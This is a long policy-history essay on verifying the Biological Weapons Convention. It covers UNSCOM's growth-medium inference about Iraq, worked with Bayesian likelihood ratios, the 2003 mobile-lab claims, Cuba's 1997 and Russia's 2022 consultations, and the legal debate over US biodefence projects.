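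UNSCOM published the growth medium figures on 10 April 1995 in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). The fourth row of the table follows from the two above it.

| Growth medium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 by the military programme's purchasing arm | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Used by all Iraqi hospitals in a year, by Iraq's own account | Under 200 kg |
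| Manufacturer's guarantee | 4 to 5 years |
| Most that hospitals could use before the guarantee ran out | About 1,000 kg |
| Found in store | Some 22,000 kg |
| Missing | Some 17,000 kg |

Iraq said that the health ministry had wanted the medium for hospital laboratories and that the size of the order was a one-off mistake. At the declared rate of use, the order would have lasted the hospitals almost two hundred years. Iraq's figures for hospital use were vague and kept changing, but even if actual use had been three times as high, the hospitals could have used only about 3 tonnes before the medium expired.

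Other details contradicted the explanation. The order left out the kinds of medium that hospitals use most. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although diagnostic laboratories normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because medium spoils quickly once open. The health ministry kept placing its own small orders, including one for a few kilograms of two products, a few months after the military buyers had imported more than two tonnes of the same products. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made it harder to believe that Iraq had made a single mistake.

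Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. By this account, Iraq had sent none of it to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not resupplied the looted hospitals from the 22 tonnes still in store. Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents it produced to prove the deliveries.

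Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals could have needed. That was evidence about its purpose in buying it, and would have been even if none of the medium were missing. The missing portion suggested that somebody had used it.

UNSCOM had other evidence too. Iraq said Al Hakam, a large plant in the desert, made animal feed, but its design included costly safety features needed only for work with infectious or toxic material. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and had named a false destination on the certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. Iraq also denied trying to order particular strains of anthrax, although the prospective supplier confirmed the attempt.

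Iraq could not account for the materials by any legitimate use. UNSCOM publicly concluded only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought them, and used some of them, to make agents for weapons. According to a later, more confident UN account quoted by FAS, UNSCOM had reached the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons, and had told Iraq so in February 1995. The public wording fits the evidence from the growth medium better, because comparing imports with uses cannot show that Iraq filled any weapons.

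### The inference as a formula

The reasoning follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | weapons) / P(evidence | peaceful use)

The prior odds are the odds that a programme is for weapons, judged before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(evidence | weapons) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the programme is for weapons. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the programme is for weapons than if it is peaceful.

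The inspectors' reports contain no such calculation, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, which is low for a government that had already used chemical weapons. Suppose also that half of all governments with such a programme would import growth medium on about this scale, and that one in two hundred without one would do so by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.005, or 100, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent.

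The result depends mainly on the second figure. If Iraq had had a vaccine industry that regularly bought tens of tonnes of medium, the probability of such an order under peaceful use might have been 0.4. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.25, and the probability of a weapons programme would rise only from 10 to 12 per cent. The quantity was informative because peaceful demand had a known, low limit, and quantity would be much less informative for something like computing power, whose peaceful uses have no obvious limit.

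Iraq's choice of excuse had lowered that ceiling. A claim that the medium was for vaccines would have been harder to dismiss on quantity alone, and the inspectors would have had to compare the purchase with the output of the vaccine plants.

Further evidence can be multiplied in only if each item adds something new. The large drums add little to the evidence from the quantity, because a clerk who ordered 39 tonnes by mistake would probably have received it in drums anyway. The false certificate adds more, but a peaceful importer might also have lied to get past wary export officials, so the certificate's likelihood ratio might be only 3. That would raise the odds from 11 to 1 to about 33 to 1.

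### From denial to admission

In late May 1995 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that Iraq's "sole reason" for cooperating was to get sanctions lifted, and that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if the prospects looked good. Ekéus reported the conversation on 20 June in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). He also told the Security Council that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete, and that supplier countries had sent more documents supporting the suspicions about Iraq's biological work.

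On 1 July Iraq admitted orally that it had run an offensive programme and produced agents, but denied having put them into weapons. UNSCOM's experts then reviewed a draft of the written declaration and advised Iraq not to submit it. The gaps in the draft seemed designed to hide the filling of weapons and the army's involvement. The experts also suspected that Iraq, which by then knew the total its figures had to match, had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium. Iraq submitted the declaration anyway on 4 August, and threatened to end all cooperation if the Council did not move towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month.

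On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan, where he received asylum. Within a week Iraq dropped its deadline, blamed him for hiding information and invited Ekéus back. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the war. Three days later, officials directed Ekéus to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel. His team found more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about nuclear work, boxed in a locked chicken house. UNSCOM described these events in the United Nations' next *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated 11 October.

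Iraq admitted the programme's purpose five weeks before Kamel left, under pressure from both the evidence and the sanctions. It admitted having the weapons only after he had gone and might reveal them himself. Even then, UNSCOM warned that the new account rested entirely on Iraq's word.

The documents also showed that UNSCOM had badly misjudged the areas where it thought its work was nearly finished. In June it had been confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. By October it had concluded that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, in a programme that ran from 1985 to 1990. Iraq had admitted only to laboratory work between 1987 and 1988. UNSCOM later explained that it had generally reached its favourable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. In biology, by contrast, it had compared Iraq's declared needs with imports that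 Iraq could not deny.

But the biological balance never became exact. In March 1998 experts from 13 countries, including Russia and China, met an Iraqi delegation in Vienna to examine Iraq's latest declaration. Their unanimous report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 April 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), found that Iraq had left out substantial imports of medium and that its consumption figures were estimates based on other estimates, including guesses at the number of failed batches. The experts concluded that nobody could determine how much medium Iraq had acquired, used, lost or kept. The original inference still held, because an import some forty times larger than hospitals could use remains suspicious even if the figures are wrong by several tonnes. But with accounts this uncertain, a small unexplained remainder proved very little.

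### The claims of 2002 and 2003

The UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until 27 November 2002. In between, governments had little to go on except old accounts and new informants. Before the war, the White House argued that Iraq had failed to account for at least 2,160 kg of growth medium, which it estimated could have produced three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. The shortfall was about 5.5 per cent of the 1988 import, and the Vienna experts had found it impossible to calculate a balance for the medium.

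If Iraq had kept a hidden stock, its accounts would almost certainly have had a gap. But Iraq had also destroyed weapons and agents in secret in 1991 and could not even give exact dates, so a gap was nearly as likely if it had kept nothing. If these probabilities were, say, 0.95 and 0.8, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, and the gap would hardly change the odds that Iraq had kept a stock. Iraq had breached its duty to account for the material in either case, but officials wrongly inferred from this breach that the anthrax existed.

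Some grounds for suspicion were stronger. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the new UN inspectorate, reported that Iraq had left about 650 kg of imported growth medium out of its latest declaration, although it had acknowledged the import in 1999. According to the text of his speech in The Independent, the omission seemed deliberate to him because the pages had been renumbered. A government with something to hide is more likely to make such an omission, but the omission does not show what that might be.

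After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team, searched the country for banned weapons. It found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium. This would have made any future balance harder to draw up, because there would have been no foreign suppliers to ask. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium for anthrax after 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, the group concluded that Iraq had abandoned its offensive biological programme by 1996.

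The most famous pre-war claim concerned mobile laboratories. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents, on lorries and railway wagons. He cited four human sources. The main one was an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let the CIA interview him. American military intelligence had marked another of the four as a fabricator in 2002, but Powell's speech still included his story. On 7 March Blix told the Council that his teams had looked for mobile facilities and had so far found no evidence of banned activity. He asked for months to finish the remaining work, but the invasion began within two weeks.

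Soon afterwards, troops found two trailers in northern Iraq fitted with tanks and pipes. Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for the weather balloons that artillery units use to measure the wind. On 28 May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper that treated this as a cover story and concluded that the trailers were for making biological agents. An important part of their case was that the trailers resembled Curveball's description. The trailers thus seemed to corroborate the same story that had made them look suspicious.

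The Iraq Survey Group examined the trailers and concluded that their makers had almost certainly designed them only to generate hydrogen, and that using them for biological agents would have been impractical. It found no evidence that Iraq had ever had mobile production plants. By then the CIA had withdrawn Curveball's reports, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story.

The analysts had set the probability of the evidence under the innocent explanation far too low. A hydrogen generator is about as likely as a biological plant to include a tank with pipes on a trailer, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An analyst who put the odds of mobile plants at 4 to 1 before seeing the trailer should have kept them at 4 to 1 afterwards. An asylum seeker also has a motive to tell a dramatic story whether or not it is true, and the Americans had too little access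 to this one to judge how strong his motive was. In 1995 the inspectors had pressed Iraq for its innocent explanation, checked it against hospital use and shown that it failed, whereas in 2003 the agencies discounted an innocent explanation that was correct.

### A finding that depended on a ceasefire

UNSCOM's conclusion about the biological programme was an investigators' finding, backed by Iraq's admission. Nobody ruled on whether Iraq had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Security Council condemned Iraq in August 1991, but for violating Resolution 687 and Iraq's nuclear safeguards agreement. There was nevertheless a case to bring under the convention. UNSCOM concluded from physical evidence that Iraq had kept some biological warheads after July 1991, when it claimed to have destroyed them all. If so, Iraq held filled weapons for a time while party to the convention, which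 Article I prohibits on any reading.

The finding took unusual power and money. By mid-1995, American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had flown 250 missions for UNSCOM. That autumn its biological inspectors were monitoring 79 sites, including universities, breweries and dairies. By the end of the year its operations had cost about $100 million, not counting the staff and equipment that governments lent. Even so, Iraq had substantially misled UNSCOM for four years.

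The Council could impose all this because Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost the war that followed, and because no permanent member wanted to protect it. Only Cuba voted against Resolution 687, while Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Soviet Union voted in favour in April 1991, when it still had a far larger biological weapons programme and could veto any attempt to subject that programme to the same inspections.

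## The complaints by Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022

The Biological Weapons Convention itself gives nobody powers like UNSCOM's. The parties held a formal consultative meeting when Cuba accused the United States of a breach in 1997, and again when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine in 2022. Neither meeting decided whether the accusation was true, and Russia then made the only Article VI complaint so far.

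### An aircraft and a crop pest

On 21 October 1996 a US State Department crop sprayer flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. It was bound for Colombia, where the United States was helping to destroy drug crops. The crew of a Cuban commercial aircraft reported that the sprayer seemed to be releasing an unknown substance. On 18 December the authorities in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops.

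VERTIC's *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), a newsletter report from a British research group on treaty verification, sets out Cuba's case. The insect comes from Asia and had already reached Haiti and other Caribbean countries, but Cuba said it had never had the insect before. The outbreak was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba nearest to those countries, and Cuban scientists dated the insect's arrival to about the time of the flight.

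Cuba asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December. The United States replied in February that the pilot had seen the Cuban aircraft below him and had turned on a smoke generator to show where he was. In May it dismissed the charge as "deliberate disinformation" and said the spray tank had held fuel for the long flight, so the aircraft could not have sprayed anything. Cuba rejected these answers, and on 30 June it asked Russia, as one of the convention's depositaries, to convene a meeting.

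It was unclear whether the convention covered insects. The British draft of 1969 had mentioned infestation as well as infection, but the negotiators lost that wording when they removed the ban on use. An article on The Trench, the website of the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, recounts how governments with doubts about this agreed to hear Cuba anyway. They included the United States, whose delegate remarked that the meeting was "not a gathering to define the convention".

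The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. The British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired it, and 81 parties attended. Cuba and the United States had half an hour each to present their cases, and the parties had only the first day for discussion. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) is two pages long and does not summarise the arguments. It records that some parties thought there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. The parties agreed to send Soutar written observations by 27 September, and he was to report by the end of the year.

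About a dozen did so. According to UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), several of them thought that Cuba had not substantiated its claim or saw no causal link between the flight and the insects, while others were unconvinced or could not reach a conclusion in the time available. Soutar wrote to all parties on 15 December that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about Cuba's concerns. His reasons included "the technical complexity of the subject" and "the passage of time". He had reportedly gone further after the August meeting, saying that nobody could draw a "direct causal link" between the flight and the outbreak. He also declared in the letter that the parties had met the requirements of Article V.

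The Cuban complaint hardly tested the general-purpose criterion, because no peaceful purpose could justify dropping a crop pest on another country's farms. The dispute was about whether this had happened. Investigators could have made some progress by comparing the genes of the Cuban insects with those of insects elsewhere in the Caribbean, and by examining whether the aircraft's equipment could have dispersed live insects or eggs. Cuba asked on the first day for some mechanism to investigate. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and Cuba did not press the point. Cuba also did not ask the UN Secretary-General to send experts, although he has the power to investigate alleged use. The United States never proposed an independent analysis that might have cleared it.

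The Trench nevertheless credits the meeting with managing the conflict, because the two governments more or less accepted that they disagreed and Cuba did not pursue the matter further.

### Russia's four items

Russia's accusation concerned laboratories in Ukraine that had received American money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons sites and to find other work for weapons scientists. In 2005 the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to stop dangerous pathogens, and the knowledge of how to use them, from spreading. Russia had also taken part in such programmes. It began making accusations about American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries in the late 2000s, first in Georgia and later in Ukraine.

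On 6 March 2022, a week and a half after invading Ukraine, Russia said its forces had found signs of an emergency clean-up meant to hide a military biological programme. Ukrainian scientists had in fact been destroying pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case an attack or untrained soldiers let them escape. Russia took its claims to the Security Council three times by mid-May. Each time, UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

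Governments usually consult under Article V before going to the Security Council. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), an expert briefing for the parties, notes that Russia went to the Security Council first. On 13 June, Russia then sent the United States a diplomatic note asking for a reply within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were unreadable and promised a response within thirty days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

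In *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Lentzos identifies four items that Russia relied on at the meeting: culture collections in Ukrainian laboratories, American funding, an American patent and a drone with a sprayer.

Only the argument about the cultures followed the wording of Article I closely. The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) cites a December 2018 inspection of the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odessa by Ukraine's own health ministry. The institute held 654 strains of bacteria, including 422 of cholera and 32 of anthrax. The inspectors found no evidence that it needed so many tubes of the same strains at different passages (successive regrowths of a culture). Only one of its three research studies in 2018 had used the living collection. Russia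 concluded that no peaceful purpose justified the holdings and that Ukraine had therefore violated Article I.

This argument has some legal force, because a state that keeps too much out of inertia can still be in breach. But a laboratory keeps reference strains so that it can recognise a disease when it appears, and may use few of them in a given year. The inspection findings also suggest neglect. Some of the material came from a defunct Odessa company and had been used to make diagnostic or immunological products. A commission was supposed to decide in 2002 whether it was worth keeping, but never did.

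Russia also counted strains and tubes but gave no weights and did not say how many a comparable institute normally holds. UNSCOM, by contrast, could compare Iraq's growth medium with the amount its hospitals used. Russia's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its paper lists 189 strains of the bacterium that causes tularaemia but only 149 stored units of it. The paper's total of more than 2,000 stored units seems to come from adding the strains to the units.

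Russia's second paper, *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), deals with the funding, which came from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. By 2020 some 30 Ukrainian laboratories were taking part. The 2005 agreement provided for copies of strains to go to the United States and treated information about the work as sensitive. Russia found it suspicious that the research covered anthrax, tularaemia and other potential weapons agents, when Ukraine's pressing health problems were diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. But a programme for preventing the spread of biological weapons would study those agents, and the Pentagon runs it because it grew out of the dismantling of Soviet arsenals.

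The United States replied that Article X of the convention encourages such cooperation and that Russia had benefited from it until ending its own participation in 2014 (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). Many of the documents that Russia described as secret had been on public websites for years.

Russia made similar claims about research on animals. It suggested that researchers were studying migratory birds as a means of delivering disease. The United States answered that the work tracked bird flu as part of an international effort encouraged by the World Health Organization. Russia also objected to a study of swine fever in wild boar near its border, but it reported that African swine fever had cost it more than 47 billion roubles since 2008, which is a good reason for veterinarians to monitor the boar.

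The patent is harder to explain as peaceful. The US patent office granted it in 2015 for an unmanned aircraft that would release infected mosquitoes, and its text presents sickness as a useful military tool. Russia argued that American law requires a complete description of an actual machine, so the container for the mosquitoes must already exist. Under that law, an inventor has to describe an invention well enough for others to make it, but need not have built it. The United States replied that a patent lets its owner stop others from producing the invention but gives the owner no right to produce it. It added that other parties, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested that the parties discuss how to handle such applications. The patent shows that somebody thought of a weapon, but it is not evidence that the American government developed one.

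The fourth item was a Turkish Bayraktar drone with a system that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Lentzos reports that the United States and Ukraine rejected all four claims, but does not report a specific response about the drone. A sprayer can also disperse pesticide, disinfectant or smoke. One on a military drone might justify a question, but without an agent or a plan to use one, it does not show its purpose.

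The method used for Iraq's growth medium gives a weak result when applied to these four items. Suppose, generously, that each was 1.2 times as likely to turn up if Ukraine had a weapons programme as if it had none, and that the items were independent. Together they would multiply the odds of a programme by about 2.1 (1.2 to the fourth power). An analyst who started with a 1 per cent probability of a programme would end at about 2 per cent.

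### How a purpose test helps a false accuser

Most of the facts in Russia's case were true. Ukraine kept anthrax, and the Pentagon paid for laboratories. Russia added the claim that the purpose was to develop weapons, which neither Ukraine nor the United States could disprove by disputing those facts. If Russia had alleged that a building in Odessa contained a tonne of anthrax, a visitor could have checked.

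An accuser could find similar facts in nearly every country with a public health service. Russia could also treat a failure to answer as evidence. Its paper to the United States said that American secrecy and neglect of its claims confirmed that they were valid. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) reports that the Russian delegation kept raising new issues while the other two delegations answered the ones they had received in advance. Zanders has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, so he is not a neutral observer, but the head of the Russian delegation also said at the end that the overwhelming majority of its claims remained unanswered.

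The accusation was useful to Russia whether or not anybody accepted it. In May 2022 its UN ambassador told the Security Council that only the military operation could stop the dangerous work in Ukraine. A diplomat told Zanders that Russia did not want answers and was mainly trying to justify the war.

### The meeting of September 2022

The second formal consultative meeting opened on 26 August 2022 with a short procedural session and continued from 5 to 9 September. Only parties and signatories could attend. They did not broadcast the meeting or keep summary records, but unlike in 1997, they published more than 70 working papers.

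The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), adopted by consensus, lists 89 parties, plus Syria, which has signed but not ratified the convention. It repeats almost word for word the 1997 sentence in which the parties welcomed both sides' efforts to clarify their positions. It then states that "no consensus was reached regarding the outcome".

Lentzos went through the national statements and other documents to establish where each state stood.

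| Position | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a breach by the United States and Ukraine | 1 | Russia |
| Supported the consultation and said or implied that Russia's questions deserved answers | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 | 35 states through an EU statement, and others such as Norway |
| Supported the convention without taking a side | 12 | South Africa, Chile |
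| Present but silent in the written record | 25 | Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Jordan |

The other two states present were the United States and Ukraine. Iran, one of the eight states in the second row, supported Russia's right to call the meeting and suggested that the United States clarify matters, but did not join the statement in which Russia and the other seven called for a follow-up. A draft of that statement was already circulating on the first day, before the United States had finished replying.

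The Russian Defence Ministry (2024) later gave a different count, in which 22 states "voted for or took a neutral position" and 21 voted against. The official report records no vote. The ministry counted only the 43 delegations that spoke, which left out states that let the Czech Republic speak for them on behalf of the EU, and it grouped neutral speakers with supporters.

### The Security Council vote

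On 24 October Russia lodged its complaint under Article VI, with a 310-page dossier that largely repeated what it had shown the parties in Geneva. It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's fifteen members, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission was to report by 30 November, but the draft did not specify how the commission would work. According to an unofficial account, Russia ignored requests from other members for a precise mandate.

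The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, France, Britain and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

The ten had agreed on this beforehand. Some, such as Albania, had dismissed the accusations outright. Others did not want such a poorly drafted text to set a precedent for Article VI. Mexico said that no commission could do the job in 28 days, and Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Several members said that a state that has failed to persuade a consultative meeting should bring new evidence to the Council. China argued that the United States and Ukraine had not fully answered Russia's questions and that a fair investigation would address the concerns.

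Lentzos concludes that 13 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. That may overstate it, because six days earlier Gabon had called for an investigation and Kenya, Ghana and India had been non-committal. Abstaining let all four stop the proposal without saying what they thought of the claims.

The vote also left open whether a permanent member can veto such a commission. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed to obtain the required number of votes, and did not mention a veto. Zanders reads this as a sign that the vote was procedural, meaning that nine votes are enough and permanent members have no veto. If he is right, nine members could set up a similar commission against the wishes of an accused permanent member. At least one permanent member's lawyers thought the vote was substantive.

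The dispute then damaged the review conference that opened on 28 November. Russia would not let the final document mention the outcomes of the consultative meeting and the Council vote, and other countries blocked Russia's own proposals. The conference ended without a final declaration.

In 2023 the United States told the parties that it considered the consultation "completed and closed". That August Russia put its questions to a working group on strengthening the convention, and said it could call further meetings whenever it had new evidence.

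In June 2026 Russia cited a new American source in support of its claims. The US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had announced evidence of long-standing American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, accused her of echoing Russian disinformation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention. But the United States had openly defended its funding in 2022, and Ukraine had described its work on dangerous pathogens to the convention's parties as early as 2004. Further proof of the funding or the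 pathogen work does not bear on what the laboratories were for.

### Whether the procedure failed

Critics of the procedure can point out that it did not clear the accused states. Even if Russia's evidence had been overwhelming, the United States and Ukraine could have refused consensus in Geneva, and the United States could have tried to veto an investigation in New York. The final report might have contained the same sentence about the lack of consensus. If that outcome was equally likely whether the accusation was true or false, it is not evidence either way.

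The international lawyer Jozef Goldblat foresaw this in 1972, when he wrote that direct consultation is "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war. A vote might have broken the deadlock. The Trench notes that the rules adopted for the 2022 meeting allowed a vote by special majority if there was still no consensus after a 48-hour delay, but the final report records no such vote.

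The 42 rejections are some evidence against Russia's claims, but weaker than their number suggests, because 35 of those states spoke through a single EU statement and many were supporting Ukraine in the war. The rejections also did not settle the matter in public. In June 2026 Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the 2022 consultation had found no evidence for Russia's claims, according to UATV English's *Ukraine Has Never Developed Biological Weapons, Foreign Ministry Says* (2026). Many parties had said so, but the meeting as a whole had reached no conclusion either way, so Ukraine has no official ruling to cite when the accusation is repeated. Several developing countries also feared that unresolved charges would discredit the peaceful cooperation from which they benefit.

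However, a body that could decide by majority might have been worse. A vote in September 2022 would probably have gone against Russia, but 37 of the states present had taken no side or said nothing. Lentzos suggests that some kept quiet for reasons of power politics. A richer or more popular accuser might win over enough of these states without better evidence than Russia had. Because a purpose test calls for judgment, governments could vote with their allies and still present the result as an honest reading of the facts. Russia's proposed commission is an example of how governments might run such an investigation.

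On this view, the limited response was appropriate because Russia's claim was weak. Russia did not get an investigation on its own terms or a legal endorsement of its reason for war, and the states it accused suffered no penalty.

The second argument is persuasive about this case, but it does not show that the procedure works. The rules that protected Ukraine and the United States from a weak accusation would also have protected the Soviet Union from a well-founded one. The main difficulty is that governments were judging facts that no independent body had examined. Many states, including the twelve that took no side, said a verification procedure would settle such questions.

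Independent access would have helped the other parties judge the accusations, though it might not have satisfied the accuser. Georgia, which had faced similar Russian charges for years, opened its Lugar research centre to foreign experts in 2018. Russia declined the invitation, saying that such visits have no formal status under the convention, and kept making the accusations.

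## United States biodefence projects and the limits of the "protective" exception

Russia's case against the Ukrainian laboratories rested largely on ordinary public health work. Two decades earlier, American agencies had run secret projects that would have supported a much stronger case. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, The New York Times, 4 September 2001) described three of them. Each imitated a step that a government or terrorist group would take towards a biological weapon. Officials defended all three as protective, a purpose Article I allows.

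### What the projects were for

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 because it had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs that release germs as a mist. It wanted to know how well the bombs worked. Its officers failed to obtain one, so the agency built a replica and tested it at Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb, and the testers used harmless bacteria instead of a pathogen.

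Project Bacchus belonged to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that later funded laboratories in Ukraine. In 1999 and 2000 its experts assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. They wanted to learn whether terrorists could build such a plant unnoticed, and whether it would give off signs that intelligence agencies could detect. The plant worked, but it made only harmless bacteria.

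The anthrax project was still a plan when the article appeared. In 1997 Russian scientists had reported that a genetically altered strain overcame Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate its soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether the strain would overcome that one too. Russia promised a sample but never sent it. The CIA drew up plans to recreate the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report of an adversary turning it into a weapon. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan as part of Project Jefferson. The agency reportedly intended to make a gram or less, and the plan involved no means of delivery.

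Enemark notes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that nearly everything public about these projects comes from the three reporters. The Pentagon did confirm the plant and the anthrax plan, and the CIA acknowledged "laboratory or experimental" work.

### The case for calling the work protective

White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said the American effort was "fully in accordance" with the convention, and the Pentagon said that lawyers, other agencies and Congress were all reviewing the work (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

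The legal case starts from the convention's permission for protective purposes and its silence about research. A government cannot design a vaccine or a detector against a weapon it does not understand. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg quotes the usual comparison that to test a bulletproof vest one has to have the bullet. The United States had already claimed this latitude before the treaty existed, when President Nixon's order of November 1969 confined the American programme to defence but allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defensive planning required it.

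The anthrax plan fits this argument best. Published research had given the Pentagon reason to doubt a vaccine that large numbers of soldiers depended on, and the Pentagon had tried to get the strain without making it. A gram of the strain would have had a specific use, unlike the shellfish toxin that the CIA had left in its vault.

The bomb replica is harder to defend, because Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" to use germs for hostile purposes. The government's best answer is that the replica was designed to measure how an enemy's bomb would behave. It had no fuse or pathogen, so it could not have hurt anyone. The CIA's lawyers accepted that the intent was defensive, and an interagency review led by a White House lawyer found no violation. A 1990 American criminal statute supports this reading, since it exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes.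 Enemark thinks this wording may have persuaded officials that Clear Vision was lawful, although a domestic statute cannot change US obligations to other parties to the Convention.

### A ban without a protective exception

Critics of the replica based their argument on Article I, which allows agents for peaceful purposes but makes no such exception for weapons and delivery equipment. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to how an object was engineered, regardless of what its owner intends to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this view, a copy of a Soviet germ bomb is designed for hostile purposes even if a scientist only wants to measure it.

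According to *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker 2004), the critics held that the drafters made the weapons ban unconditional so that a violator could not collect every component of a weapon under cover of defensive research. During the government's internal debate in 2000, a State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation".

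The article's wording favors the critics of Clear Vision. The missing fuse helps the government less than it might seem, because the article covers "equipment" as well as finished weapons. But the critics' reading is also awkward, because it would forbid a government museum to display an old germ bomb, as Enemark accepts.

Enemark cites James Leonard, the American who led the treaty negotiations, for the view that the drafters never meant to permit delivery devices for defence. But in September 2001 Leonard told the Times reporters that research on germs or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and that the projects as they described them were "foolish, but not illegal". In 1975 he had given senators similarly mixed answers about the shellfish toxin.

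Bacchus is easier to defend. Enemark suggests the plant might count as equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, but a plant makes germs and does not disperse them. If fermenting equipment were enough, vaccine factories would count too.

The argument over the anthrax strain depends on the word "types", because a critic could say that a strain able to defeat a vaccine has no peaceful use in any quantity. Enemark thinks it fairer to treat the plan as protective, since it copied a threat already described in print. He is much more doubtful about inventing threats, and quotes the historian of science Susan Wright, who argues that making an organism is unjustified without evidence of a threat. In 2003, government-sponsored scientists at Saint Louis University altered a pox virus that can infect people, reportedly to see how easily someone might do the same to smallpox.

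Colonel Gerald Parker, a Department of Homeland Security official, described a similar limit in an interview that Tucker quotes. He said his department would not run "what-if" studies but might need to reproduce an enhanced germ if validated information suggested that somebody else had one. This limit gives "protective" a definite meaning, but outsiders could not check whether the department kept to it when the information was secret.

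### Where American officials had drawn the line before

American officials had earlier read the exception more narrowly. In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, issued guidelines on what the convention allowed. They covered masks, filters, detectors, decontamination and "vulnerability studies". Tucker points out that they did not authorise new pathogens or weapon-building techniques for assessing threats.

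In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who had directed the army's medical institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate that vaccine work and weapons work look much alike during basic research and then diverge. He classed efforts to make a germ more virulent, and work on dissemination and delivery, as prohibited. Leitenberg reports that the institute later declined to recreate the Russian anthrax strain, partly because doing so might infringe the convention. The Defense Intelligence Agency's plan therefore went ahead after army biodefence specialists had turned down the same work.

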